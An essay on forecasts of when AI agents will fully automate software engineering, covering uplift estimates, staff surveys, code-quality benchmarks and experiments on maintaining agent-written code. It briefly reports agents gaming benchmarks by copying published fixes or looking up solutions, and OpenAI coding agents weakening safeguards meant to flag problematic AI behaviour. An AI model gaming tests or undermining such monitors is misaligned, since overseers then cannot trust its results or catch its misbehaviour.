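The forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a new model on December 31, 2025, which added a milestone called the automated coder. According to their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The company doesn't have to want to give up its agents or dismiss its engineers. Suppose the engineers can do 100 units of coding a month without AI, the agents can do 60 without the engineers, and together they do 400. The company would lose 300 units by giving up the agents and 340 by dismissing the engineers, so it would rather do neither. It has no AC, even though AI has quadrupled its output, because if it had to choose, it would keep the engineers, who can do more alone than the agents can.

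A year later the agents might manage 150 units alone and 900 with the engineers. Without the engineers, output would now fall by 750 units, more than twice the earlier loss, but without the agents it would fall by 800. The company has an AC, even though its engineers are more valuable to it than ever. The milestone depends on how much the agents and the engineers could each do alone, which a company that uses both never observes directly. An executive's claim that the company could not manage without its engineers is therefore no reason to think that the milestone is far off, and a claim that nobody could go back to working without agents doesn't show that it has arrived.

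Writing all the code is not enough for an AC either. Claude Code wrote every line that Cherny merged in December 2025, but Cherny told it what to work on and decided what to keep. The forced choice depends on how much the agents would achieve if he and his fellow engineers left. The share of lines is weak evidence of this, because an engineer may spend the day working out what the agents should do and write no code. A company could also have an AC while its engineers still wrote a tenth of the code by hand, if it would lose more by giving up the agents than by losing the engineers.

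Anyone who uses the AC as a test should say who leaves the company and for how long. The company dismisses its software engineers but not its researchers or managers. If the researchers can program, they will take over much of the work of directing the agents, and the agents won't really be on their own. At a company where everybody does both jobs, it isn't clear who would have to leave. The result may also depend on how long the agents work without the engineers. They might keep a large program running for a month without the people who understand it, then slowly ruin its structure over two years, as the later programmers did with Naur's compiler.

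### Why the milestone changed

The AI Futures Project describes the superhuman coder (SC) as similar to the automated coder (AC) but somewhat stronger. A company with an SC would surely rather lose its 200 engineers than 6,000 agents that are each 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers, so an SC would also meet the AC definition. But agents that use 40% of a company's chips and do one and a half times as much coding as its engineers would meet the AC definition and still fall far short of the SC definition.

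The AC definition avoids the arbitrary numbers, which probably helps explain the switch. Once a company would rather lose its engineers than its agents, AI can do the coding by itself, whereas nothing special happens when an agent goes from 29 to 30 times human speed. The numbers also made the SC harder to forecast. Lifland later found that he had reasoned about cost and speed when he should have considered speed and the number of copies. Fixing the mistake would have changed his estimate for the cost and speed gap from 6.9 months to 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data. The AC's disadvantage is that it depends on a hypothetical layoff, whereas one could in principle count and time the agents in the SC definition.

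Even after the milestone changed, nobody knew how long a time horizon it would require. For the SC, Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon on METR's tasks was ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. One reason the estimates are so high is that the people who set METR's task times don't know the code. They took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to resolve issues in METR's software.

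The shape of the trend caused even more trouble. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all of them is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this assumption the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months of March 2025, so agents would meet any requirement, whether one month or 1,200 years, by the end of 2028. With a constant doubling time, the horizon takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, to grow from 15 minutes in early 2025 to ten working years. Evidence from short tasks can't show which assumption is right. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's newer model on the same grounds. That model has 33 parameters,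 and changing the one that controls superexponential growth can move the predicted arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049.

### Extrapolating the uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to a measure that is closer to what the AC is about. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the three forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, which is the gain. In their simplest model, the gain doubles at a constant rate:

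*U*(*t*) − 1 = (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *U*₀ is the present uplift and *d* is the doubling time. If the AC corresponds to an uplift of *U*_AC, the time until it arrives is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x uplift in August, a 5-month doubling time for the gain (uplift minus 1), and a 20x uplift at the AC. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that takes about 21 months and puts the AC in May 2028.

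The 20x comes from a view about what the last stretch of automation will be like, not from the definition of the AC. In the invented example, the company had an AC when its engineers were only nine times as productive with agents as without them. If agents did 95% of the engineers' old work in no time and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, the uplift would be 1/0.05, or 20x. Agents that good could probably do the last 5% too, even if inefficiently, and the company could then manage without the engineers. The forecasters' full model gives a median of 32x, but they think this is a little too high because the model ignores such inefficient workarounds. Using 32x would move the forecast date of the AC three or four months later.

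The starting point and the doubling time matter more. Anthropic surveyed its staff about their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4x. In a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven months earlier, the median was 1.25x. The gain (the multiplier minus one) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models, the AI Futures Project corrects the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

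Starting from 4x, the gain has to grow from 3 to 19, which takes 2.7 doublings, or a little over nine months. If we count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AC arrives in January 2027. But the correction treats Mythos Preview as if it had come out five or six months later, which would put it on the trend line. If we count from that later date, the AC arrives in the summer of 2027.

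The table shows how many months it takes to reach 20x from other starting points. The 1.04x comes from METR's second productivity trial, and Kokotajlo considers it roughly a lower bound on the present uplift. The 1.75x is a Redwood Research estimate for research engineering at Anthropic.

| Present uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 |
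| 1.75x | 16 | 23 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 |

Even a very large disagreement about today's uplift moves the date by only a few years, because the model assumes rapid growth from any starting point. If growth slowed, all these numbers would be too low.

### Whether the staff of AI companies know their own uplift

Self-reports are an unreliable basis for the model. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and Anthropic's employees may want to believe in their own product. The forecasters expect such a bias, but point out that it affects the doubling time only if it changes over time.

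They are right about a constant bias. If everybody reports three times the true gain, an answer of 4x means a true uplift of 2x. The gain still doubles every 3.5 months, and the AC arrives only five or six months later than the survey implies. A growing bias would delay the AC much more. If the 1.25x was accurate but the 4x should have been 2x, the gain doubled only twice over the corrected period of about twelve and a half months. The doubling time would then be over six months, and the AC would be 27 months away instead of nine.

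The two surveys differed enough for this to be a real worry. Respondents to the earlier one were selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and its result is a median, not a geometric mean. The type of average can make a large difference. In another of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models), heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x but a mean of more than 3x, according to the forum user wunan. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

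It is also unclear what the 4x means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several things that people call uplift:

- Serial acceleration is how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off.
- Parallel acceleration is how many times as many employees it would need instead.
- Current-work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
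- The share of work that AI does can refer to lines of code or to something else, and is hard to convert into any of the others.

An employee could truthfully give very different answers. Suppose a week's work took 40 hours with agents and would have taken 160 by hand, mostly because it included tools and charts that nobody would have made by hand. The current-work acceleration is 4x. But if the employee would gladly swap the agents for the ability to do 64 hours' work in a 40-hour week, the serial acceleration is only 1.6x. Anthropic published the 4x figure without making clear which kind of uplift it meant.

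The essay's own guess for Anthropic's serial acceleration was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If a true serial acceleration of 4x came to light, the essay's median date for the AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. To calculate the effect on research, it uses a formula like Cotra's with slightly different weights. Algorithmic progress is proportional to

(labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

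If labour is four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The essay attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a serial acceleration of about 5.3x. Anthropic had written that this doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. The gap makes it doubtful that the survey's 4x was a serial acceleration.

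Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's staff merge per day, rather than by asking people how fast they are. He put the increase into several standard economic models, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. In all of the models, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and his estimate would be too high if agents write longer or worse code.

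METR's inside assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 provides another check. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it as showing that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying Redwood Research's formula in reverse gives a serial labour acceleration of about 3.7x. This is close to the survey result that had seemed implausible, although staff had newer models by October. The estimate covers all research labour, not just coding, and depends on METR's assessment, which is itself uncertain.

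Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that another likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration is additional computing power for experiments. In the formula, experiments count for almost as much as labour. If Anthropic ran twice as many experiments, algorithms would improve 1.37 times as fast without any help from agents, and a labour acceleration of only about 2.1x would explain the rest.

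### The forecasts and their revisions

The table gives the forecasters' own medians, which allow for considerations outside their models. The wording of the milestone changes twice.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
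| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, according to all the forecasters |

In the models of April 2025, 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*, was one of the most likely years, but it was not the median of any of the three forecasts after the forecasters had allowed for factors outside the models. In May 2025, Lifland revised his two models, partly to give more weight to diminishing returns in research, which made their medians 15 to 18 months later. The forecasters also found a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the SC and had shifted one model's median by about nine months.

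The forecast dates for the AC moved earlier between December and April because agents improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower requirement may well be reasonable, but it accounts for part of his revision. With a doubling time of four months, it alone brings the AC forward by about six months.

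By August the forecasters had three ways of estimating when the AC would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Brendan Halstead thought the full model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

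*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared events with the original scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to about 75%, which would put the AC in mid-2027 if it continued. But the figure is an aggregate that covers much besides coding, and progress on uplift was much further behind schedule than the rest.

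The November forecast shifted from coding to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is roughly an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Such an AI would presumably make the company's software engineers dispensable too, so an SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then. METR's assessment was the main reason for the change. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. A surprise of that size is a reason to distrust the model as well as to expect an earlier date, and the forecasters could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong with it. Their simple extrapolation of staff-reported uplift still gives mid-2028 for the SAR, later than their other methods.

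All the recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

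## Software design and architecture as part of coding

An AI could design software badly and still meet the definition of an automated coder. The standard a software engineer proposed in December 2025 leaves less room for bad design, because a superhuman coder's pull requests must pass a competent team's review without steering.

Tests help reviewers find out whether a change works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists what else open-source maintainers look for before they merge a change. The change should break nothing else, touch only what it needs to, and come with tests that would catch the fault. It should also be readable and follow the project's conventions and sound design patterns.

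Suppose some hotels on the booking site show a price of zero. An agent could make the site hide every hotel without a price, and a test that looks for zeros would pass. A reviewer would object that hotels are now missing from the search and that the program that imports prices is still broken. Or suppose the agent writes a new function to display prices although the site already has one. Both functions work, but anyone who later adds a currency has to know that both exist.

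Lu and colleagues give a real example of a change that works but makes a later change riskier. The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function, which adds the word "warning" and prints the message to the error output. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line only and printed the other lines directly. Users see the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. In the benchmark, this is a reason to reject the change.

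### Competent or superhuman

Taken literally, the engineer's standard describes a competent coder rather than a superhuman one, because members of competent teams get their changes through review every week.

The engineer presumably assumed that the agent would be fast. An agent that designed as well as an ordinary good colleague, but in minutes and for a few dollars, would do something no person can do. If speed and cost count, it is reasonable to call an agent superhuman once it meets the engineer's standard. But if a superhuman coder has to design better than the best engineers, passing review is much too easy a test. Review also can't rank coders who nearly always pass, even if one of them writes a program that stays easy to extend for ten years and the other doesn't.

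A new employee asks colleagues where a change belongs, and reviewers routinely send back first drafts. If "without steering" rules out all of that, the standard is harder in this respect than the one teams apply to people, who are rarely expected to work without such help. A fairer test would let the agent ask the same questions and receive the same review comments as a new colleague.

A more serious problem is that reviewers see one pull request at a time. Twenty changes can each look reasonable but together leave the hotel site with four ways of storing a date. An agent could pass every review and still design software poorly, so the standard also needs to check what happens when others build on the agent's work.

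### Resuming a session after a lost connection

The engineer supported the standard with an example from the same day, which *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* records. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. The engineer wanted a program to resume a session when a client (the part that runs on the user's device) reconnects to the server.

Suppose the server is working on a task from 12:00 to 12:05, and the client disconnects at 12:01 and reconnects at 12:03. The client's copy of the session is now out of date, so the server has to send a new one. Under Claude's plan, the server would still send that copy as soon as the client reconnected. The task's result wouldn't exist yet, so the client would never receive the result.

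The engineer thought of a better design. The server kept a queue of commands for each session, and a reconnecting client could add a synchronise command to that queue. The command would wait behind the running task and go out at 12:05 with the result included. Claude then wrote this design into its plan correctly, including the exact code changes.

When Claude carried out the plan, it left out the change that puts the command in the queue. End-to-end tests, which run the client and the server together, caught the omission. Claude then made the server synchronise after every task, without going back to the plan. This would get the result to the client in the case above, but the server would also send unnecessary copies. And if a client reconnected while no task was running, the synchronisation would not happen until the next task ended, whereas a queued command would run at once. The engineer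 told Claude to reread the plan, and it saw and corrected the mistake.

Sending the copy too early was a design error. Claude had to work out when the server should synchronise and which existing part of the program could make it wait, and that work arguably falls outside the narrow definition of a coder's job. Leaving out a step was an execution error, which counts against Claude even under the narrow definition, because Claude had already settled the specification in its own words. The workaround was also mostly an execution error, because the plan already contained the right fix, though it takes some sense of design to see why synchronising after every task is a bad idea.

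The example supports the engineer's point about design less clearly than the engineer thought. It is at least as much evidence against the commenter's claim that the same model was superhuman at "pure coding tasks". It also covers only one feature on one day, with a model that is now a year old. An agent that compares its finished code with its plan would catch the missing step, and this check is easy to automate. Finding the right design is harder to automate, although here a test that drops the connection in the middle of a task would have exposed the wrong design. By contrast, no test of current behaviour would fail because of the price function or the half-converted warnings.

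### What maintainers rejected

The best evidence that code can pass tests and still fail review comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests, covering 95 issues, by five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

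The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Benchmark scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than the raw ones.

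Only some of the rejections were about design. The maintainers sorted the rejected changes into those that failed to fix the problem, those that broke other code, and those of poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but it also produced more changes that passed without solving the issue. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

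The comparison favors people in some ways and agents in others. The people had already received review feedback on their changes, while each agent got a single attempt. For this reason, METR says the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally insist on. The issues were also small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for architectural decisions.

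Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, which raises doubts about using review as the test of a superhuman coder. An agent that passed every review would be doing better than the people whose work is already in the program. Some of the rejections were probably a matter of taste, since the maintainers judged the average human change to be 90% of the way to being mergeable.

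METR does not seem to have repeated the review with newer models. The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is older than the one in the engineer's example, so the finding that about half would fail does not show how the agents of late 2026 would do.

### Newer agents under stricter review

Two companies now run benchmarks meant to automate a maintainer's judgement, and both have tested models from the autumn of 2026. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing the criteria that a change to their project must meet. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

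In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and no other model in the company's comparison reached 30%. A solution can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points for style, so the share of changes that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as the score.

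The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition thinks agents still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term consequences of a change. Its product would benefit if customers thought agents were good at this, which makes the admission more credible. But a company that has just launched a hard benchmark also has an incentive to report that models do poorly on it.

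The other benchmark is Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, with 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Its instructions read like a message to a colleague. One sample describes a production fault in 549 characters, while a sample from the older SWE-bench Pro uses 5,888 characters and lists the functions to write. The agent therefore has to decide much more itself. A solve is "basic" if it passes all the tests, and "tasteful" if it also avoids bloat, follows the project's practices and compares well enough with an expert's solution.

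The last column of the table divides one rate by the other.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of working solutions that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

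Even for the best models, more than a third of working solutions fail on quality. That share fell a lot between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but nearly all the progress since then has come from getting more solutions to work. The newly solved tasks may be harder to solve elegantly, so the slowdown in quality gains doesn't prove that agents have stopped getting better at design.

These scores also depend on how Snorkel sets up the benchmark. In Ehrenberg (2026), *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 led four models in July on working code with 56.8% but came last on taste with 15.9%. In Snorkel's current table, its taste score is 29.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge taste, and both are weaker than many of the models they grade, although Snorkel calibrated them against human reviewers. Snorkel also dropped five tasks because agents cheated by copying fixes from newer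 published versions of the software, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition guards against similar behaviour on FrontierCode by giving zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

### Choosing an architecture and living with it

A pull request to an established project tests whether an agent can respect a design somebody else chose. Testing the agent's own design choices requires letting it start from nothing and then repeatedly changing the requirements. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 36 programs and 196 steps. At each step, the agent received a new description of what the program should do and its own earlier code, but had no memory of writing that code.

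One of the programs searches source code. The first version handles only Python, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third matches patterns in the structure of code instead of its text, the fourth makes automatic repairs, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of the program for the second version and again for the fifth. If it puts the language-specific code behind a common interface, it can add a language without changing the rest. The specification covers only commands and output, so the agent has to choose the design itself.

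None of the 15 models solved any program from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of the steps. This low figure is weaker evidence of poor architecture than it looks, because a model fails a step if it fails a single test, including tests of unusual cases that the description never spelled out and tests from earlier steps. On the functions that the description explicitly mentioned, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of the time. Across all models, that rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a program to 35.5% at the end. Poor early decisions may explain the fall, but the later steps may also be harder.

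Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the structure itself. They give each function a weight

*weight* = *complexity* × √(*lines of code*)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. "Structural erosion" is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 20 × 10 = 200, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, which weigh 4 × 4 = 16 each. Its erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If the agent keeps adding special cases to the big function, the number goes up.

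It rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects written by people. The human projects deteriorated too, but less often and by less. When asked for clean code, the agents started with better code, but it got worse at the same pace, and each step cost about 12% more on average.

This comparison is rough, because a large function is not always a bad one and the human projects were different programs with different histories. But the pattern resembles what happened to Naur's compiler.

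Newer models have hardly changed the result. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard for the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.3% of the steps and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%. Their erosion scores, 0.56 and 0.70, are within the range of the models that Orlanski and colleagues tested in the spring. This is surprising, given how much else has improved since then, and it is the strongest reason to think that agents' architecture has lagged behind their code. Opus 5.5 also leads Snorkel's listing for LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries (collections of reusable code) for other agents to use. Its score of 48.9% would be more informative if it could be compared with the score of a library designed by a person.

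Two other papers from March 2026, which tested older models, support the same conclusion. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) checks whether a change that works also keeps the program easy to extend and test. The average system managed this in 36.2% of cases and the best in 57.1%. *SWE-CI* (2026) scores agents by whether later changes to their code succeed, and reports that the leading models of the time struggled to maintain quality over a long series of changes.

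### Building on an agent's code

If bad structure matters, it should make later work harder. Two experiments tested this by giving an agent the same task on human-written and agent-written code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had agents fill them in, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to resolve the next issue, starting from either the human version or the agent's.

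The agents usually did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code. Their success rates fell by an average of about 4 percentage points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. In four of the sixteen comparisons, the agents did at least as well on agent-written code. Of the 454 cases where the two versions led to different outcomes, 64% favoured the human version. The four models tested were from 2025 and early 2026 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

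Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors predicted the difference better than the usual measures of complexity, which generally failed to explain it. In other words, the agent's version passed the tests but behaved slightly differently in situations the tests didn't cover, and the next change involved one of those situations.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of the agent's own. They tested five agent systems with two recent but inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

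Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own earlier code than when building on the developers' code. If all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. This was mostly because the earlier work was wrong. In 68% of cases the agent started from code that already failed tests for an earlier change, and it almost never fixed the errors. Where its earlier code did pass those tests and hadn't already solved the new task, it succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% on the developers' code. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out all but a tiny disadvantage for the agent's code in this setting.

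An agent's design choices in one task can make it fail a later one. In one case, the task was to make a scheduling library run under Python 3. The developer defined a substitute for an outdated function once, for the whole file, while the agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash, rewrote only the places that the task used. The agent could solve a later task when it started from the developer's code, but failed the same task when it started from its own code.

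The two experiments suggest that much of what reviewers call poor design by agents is faulty behaviour that nobody has tested for yet, which better testing can find. But the advice to make sure earlier tests pass was hard to follow in Pan and colleagues' experiment, because they hid those tests and the agents didn't know they were failing them. The changes in that experiment were also small, with a median of 17 lines, and agents made only three in a row, whereas the compiler's history covers ten years.

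### If agents do the maintenance

People value clean structure because they have to read code and can keep only a little of it in mind. An agent can reread the hotel site's whole search module every time it changes a line, and it can work with two functions that both display prices. If agents also do the maintenance, a team could accept worse structure in return for speed. A commenter on the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* already does this on a one-person project. The commenter merges everything the agent proposes, deals with problems later, and reports moving faster despite the worse code.

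The experiment by Pan and colleagues partly supports this. When agents succeeded on both versions, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on their own code than on the other version. But agents also need to know that there are two functions, and Patel and colleagues specifically measured agents maintaining agents' code. A one-person project can also tolerate mistakes that a bank can't.

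People still do most of this maintenance. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made about 83% of the later changes to files that agents had written. Those files were changed less often than human-written ones, and the changes were smaller. This might mean that the code was stable, that hardly anyone used it, or that people found it hard to understand and left it alone.

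Agents may also design better than these benchmarks suggest when someone asks them to. In SlopCodeBench's main runs, agents were told only to solve the problem. The commenter who had Claude do weeks of coding in a few hours began by asking it to propose a design, then said what to change. The corrections matter, and the engineer with the lost connection got a bad proposal from the same model. But commenting on a proposal takes much less skill and time than inventing one, and an engineer who works this way leaves some of the designing to the agent.

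Human programmers set a lower standard than complaints about agents imply. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the original human solutions for FrontierCode 2.0 did not handle, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution now differs from the change that the project merged. In one of these tasks, an auditing agent found a security hole. People also chose to publish the 473 projects that outperformed the agents on structure, and much of the code that companies keep private may be worse. The average company's programmers would fail many of Cognition's tasks, and so would an agent that designed software only as well as they do.

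## Steering an agent and who gets credit for the result

In most benchmarks, an agent gets a task and works alone until it finishes. At work, a person usually tells the agent what to do, answers its questions, interrupts it and decides whether to keep the result. Human engineers have bosses and reviewers too, and people don't usually take that as a sign that they can't code. Many engineers still consider this steering the main reason not to call agents superhuman coders, however good the code is.

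Steering can mean choosing the goal, choosing the approach, correcting the agent midway or judging the result. An agent may need a person for one of these but not the others, and not every such need counts against it as a coder.

### What the person contributes

Suppose the owner of the hotel site wants guests to be able to cancel online. Choosing that goal isn't coding in either the narrow or the broad sense. A freelance engineer who builds whatever clients ask for is still an engineer, so an agent that waits for somebody to give it a goal can be a coder too. But if the agent can't handle "let guests cancel" and a person has to split the job into twelve requests and put them in the right order, that person has planned the work as well as chosen the goal.

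Such planning is part of choosing the approach. Someone might also tell the agent to record each cancellation in the booking's history instead of deleting the booking, so that the site can work out refunds later. This instruction is part of the specification in the narrow sense of "coder", so needing it doesn't count against the agent. It does count heavily against the agent in the broad sense, which includes deciding how to represent a cancellation. But even senior engineers usually work within limits set by others, and an engineer who asks about a company rule on which database to use doesn't lack skill.

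Whether a midway correction counts against an agent depends on what the correction contains. If the owner interrupts to say that Japanese hotels have their own cancellation rules, that doesn't count against the agent, because a human engineer would have needed to be told too. But an agent that has to be reminded of a rule in the original request has not followed its specification, which is a failure even for a narrow coder. The engineer whose program had to resume a session after a lost connection made both kinds of correction, first supplying a better design and later telling Claude to reread a plan that already contained the answer.

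Nearly every software company reviews its engineers' code, so review alone can't disqualify an agent from being a superhuman coder, but needing the review can. If a reviewer approves 100 changes in a row without comment and none of them causes trouble, the agent could have managed without the reviewer. If the reviewer instead sends 40 of them back, the agent depends on someone who can identify those 40.

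Some human review would continue even if agents always wrote good code, because a company may not trust them to follow its rules. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A person who checks for such behaviour is not making up for an agent's lack of programming skill.

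### If the person leaves

The argument against giving agents the credit is that the work fails without the person, so the agent is at most an instrument that the real coder uses. This is quite convincing in the case of the lost connection, because some users would never have received their results under Claude's original plan.

Removing a person or an agent from a project shows whether they were necessary, but to find out who did the coding, one has to look at what each contributed. Human engineers' work also fails if their colleagues leave. Without the owner, nobody would ask for online cancellations, and without reviewers, more faults would reach the guests. The same problem arises when an engineer steers an agent. Suppose a feature is due on Friday, the engineer would need three weeks to write it, and the agent alone would build the wrong thing. If either leaves, there is no usable feature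 on Friday, so judging by who was necessary would give each of them all the credit, which is impossible.

OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is a large share, but an automated coder would have to be as valuable as all of a company's software engineers. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have been thinking of the colleagues they would miss least.

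A better argument against agents is that people learn from being steered. An engineer who has been told about the Japanese cancellation rules will probably remember them next month, but an agent will know about them only if they are in its notes, so someone may have to repeat the correction. Good engineers also ask before they go wrong. If an agent doesn't ask, someone has to catch its mistakes, which takes far more attention than answering a question.

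Agents sometimes ask a person to make a decision. Anthropic describes a case, relayed by The Rundown AI, in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a pipeline (a chain of programs that pass data along), fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer only had to make that decision, which many companies would reserve for a senior person no matter who wrote the fix.

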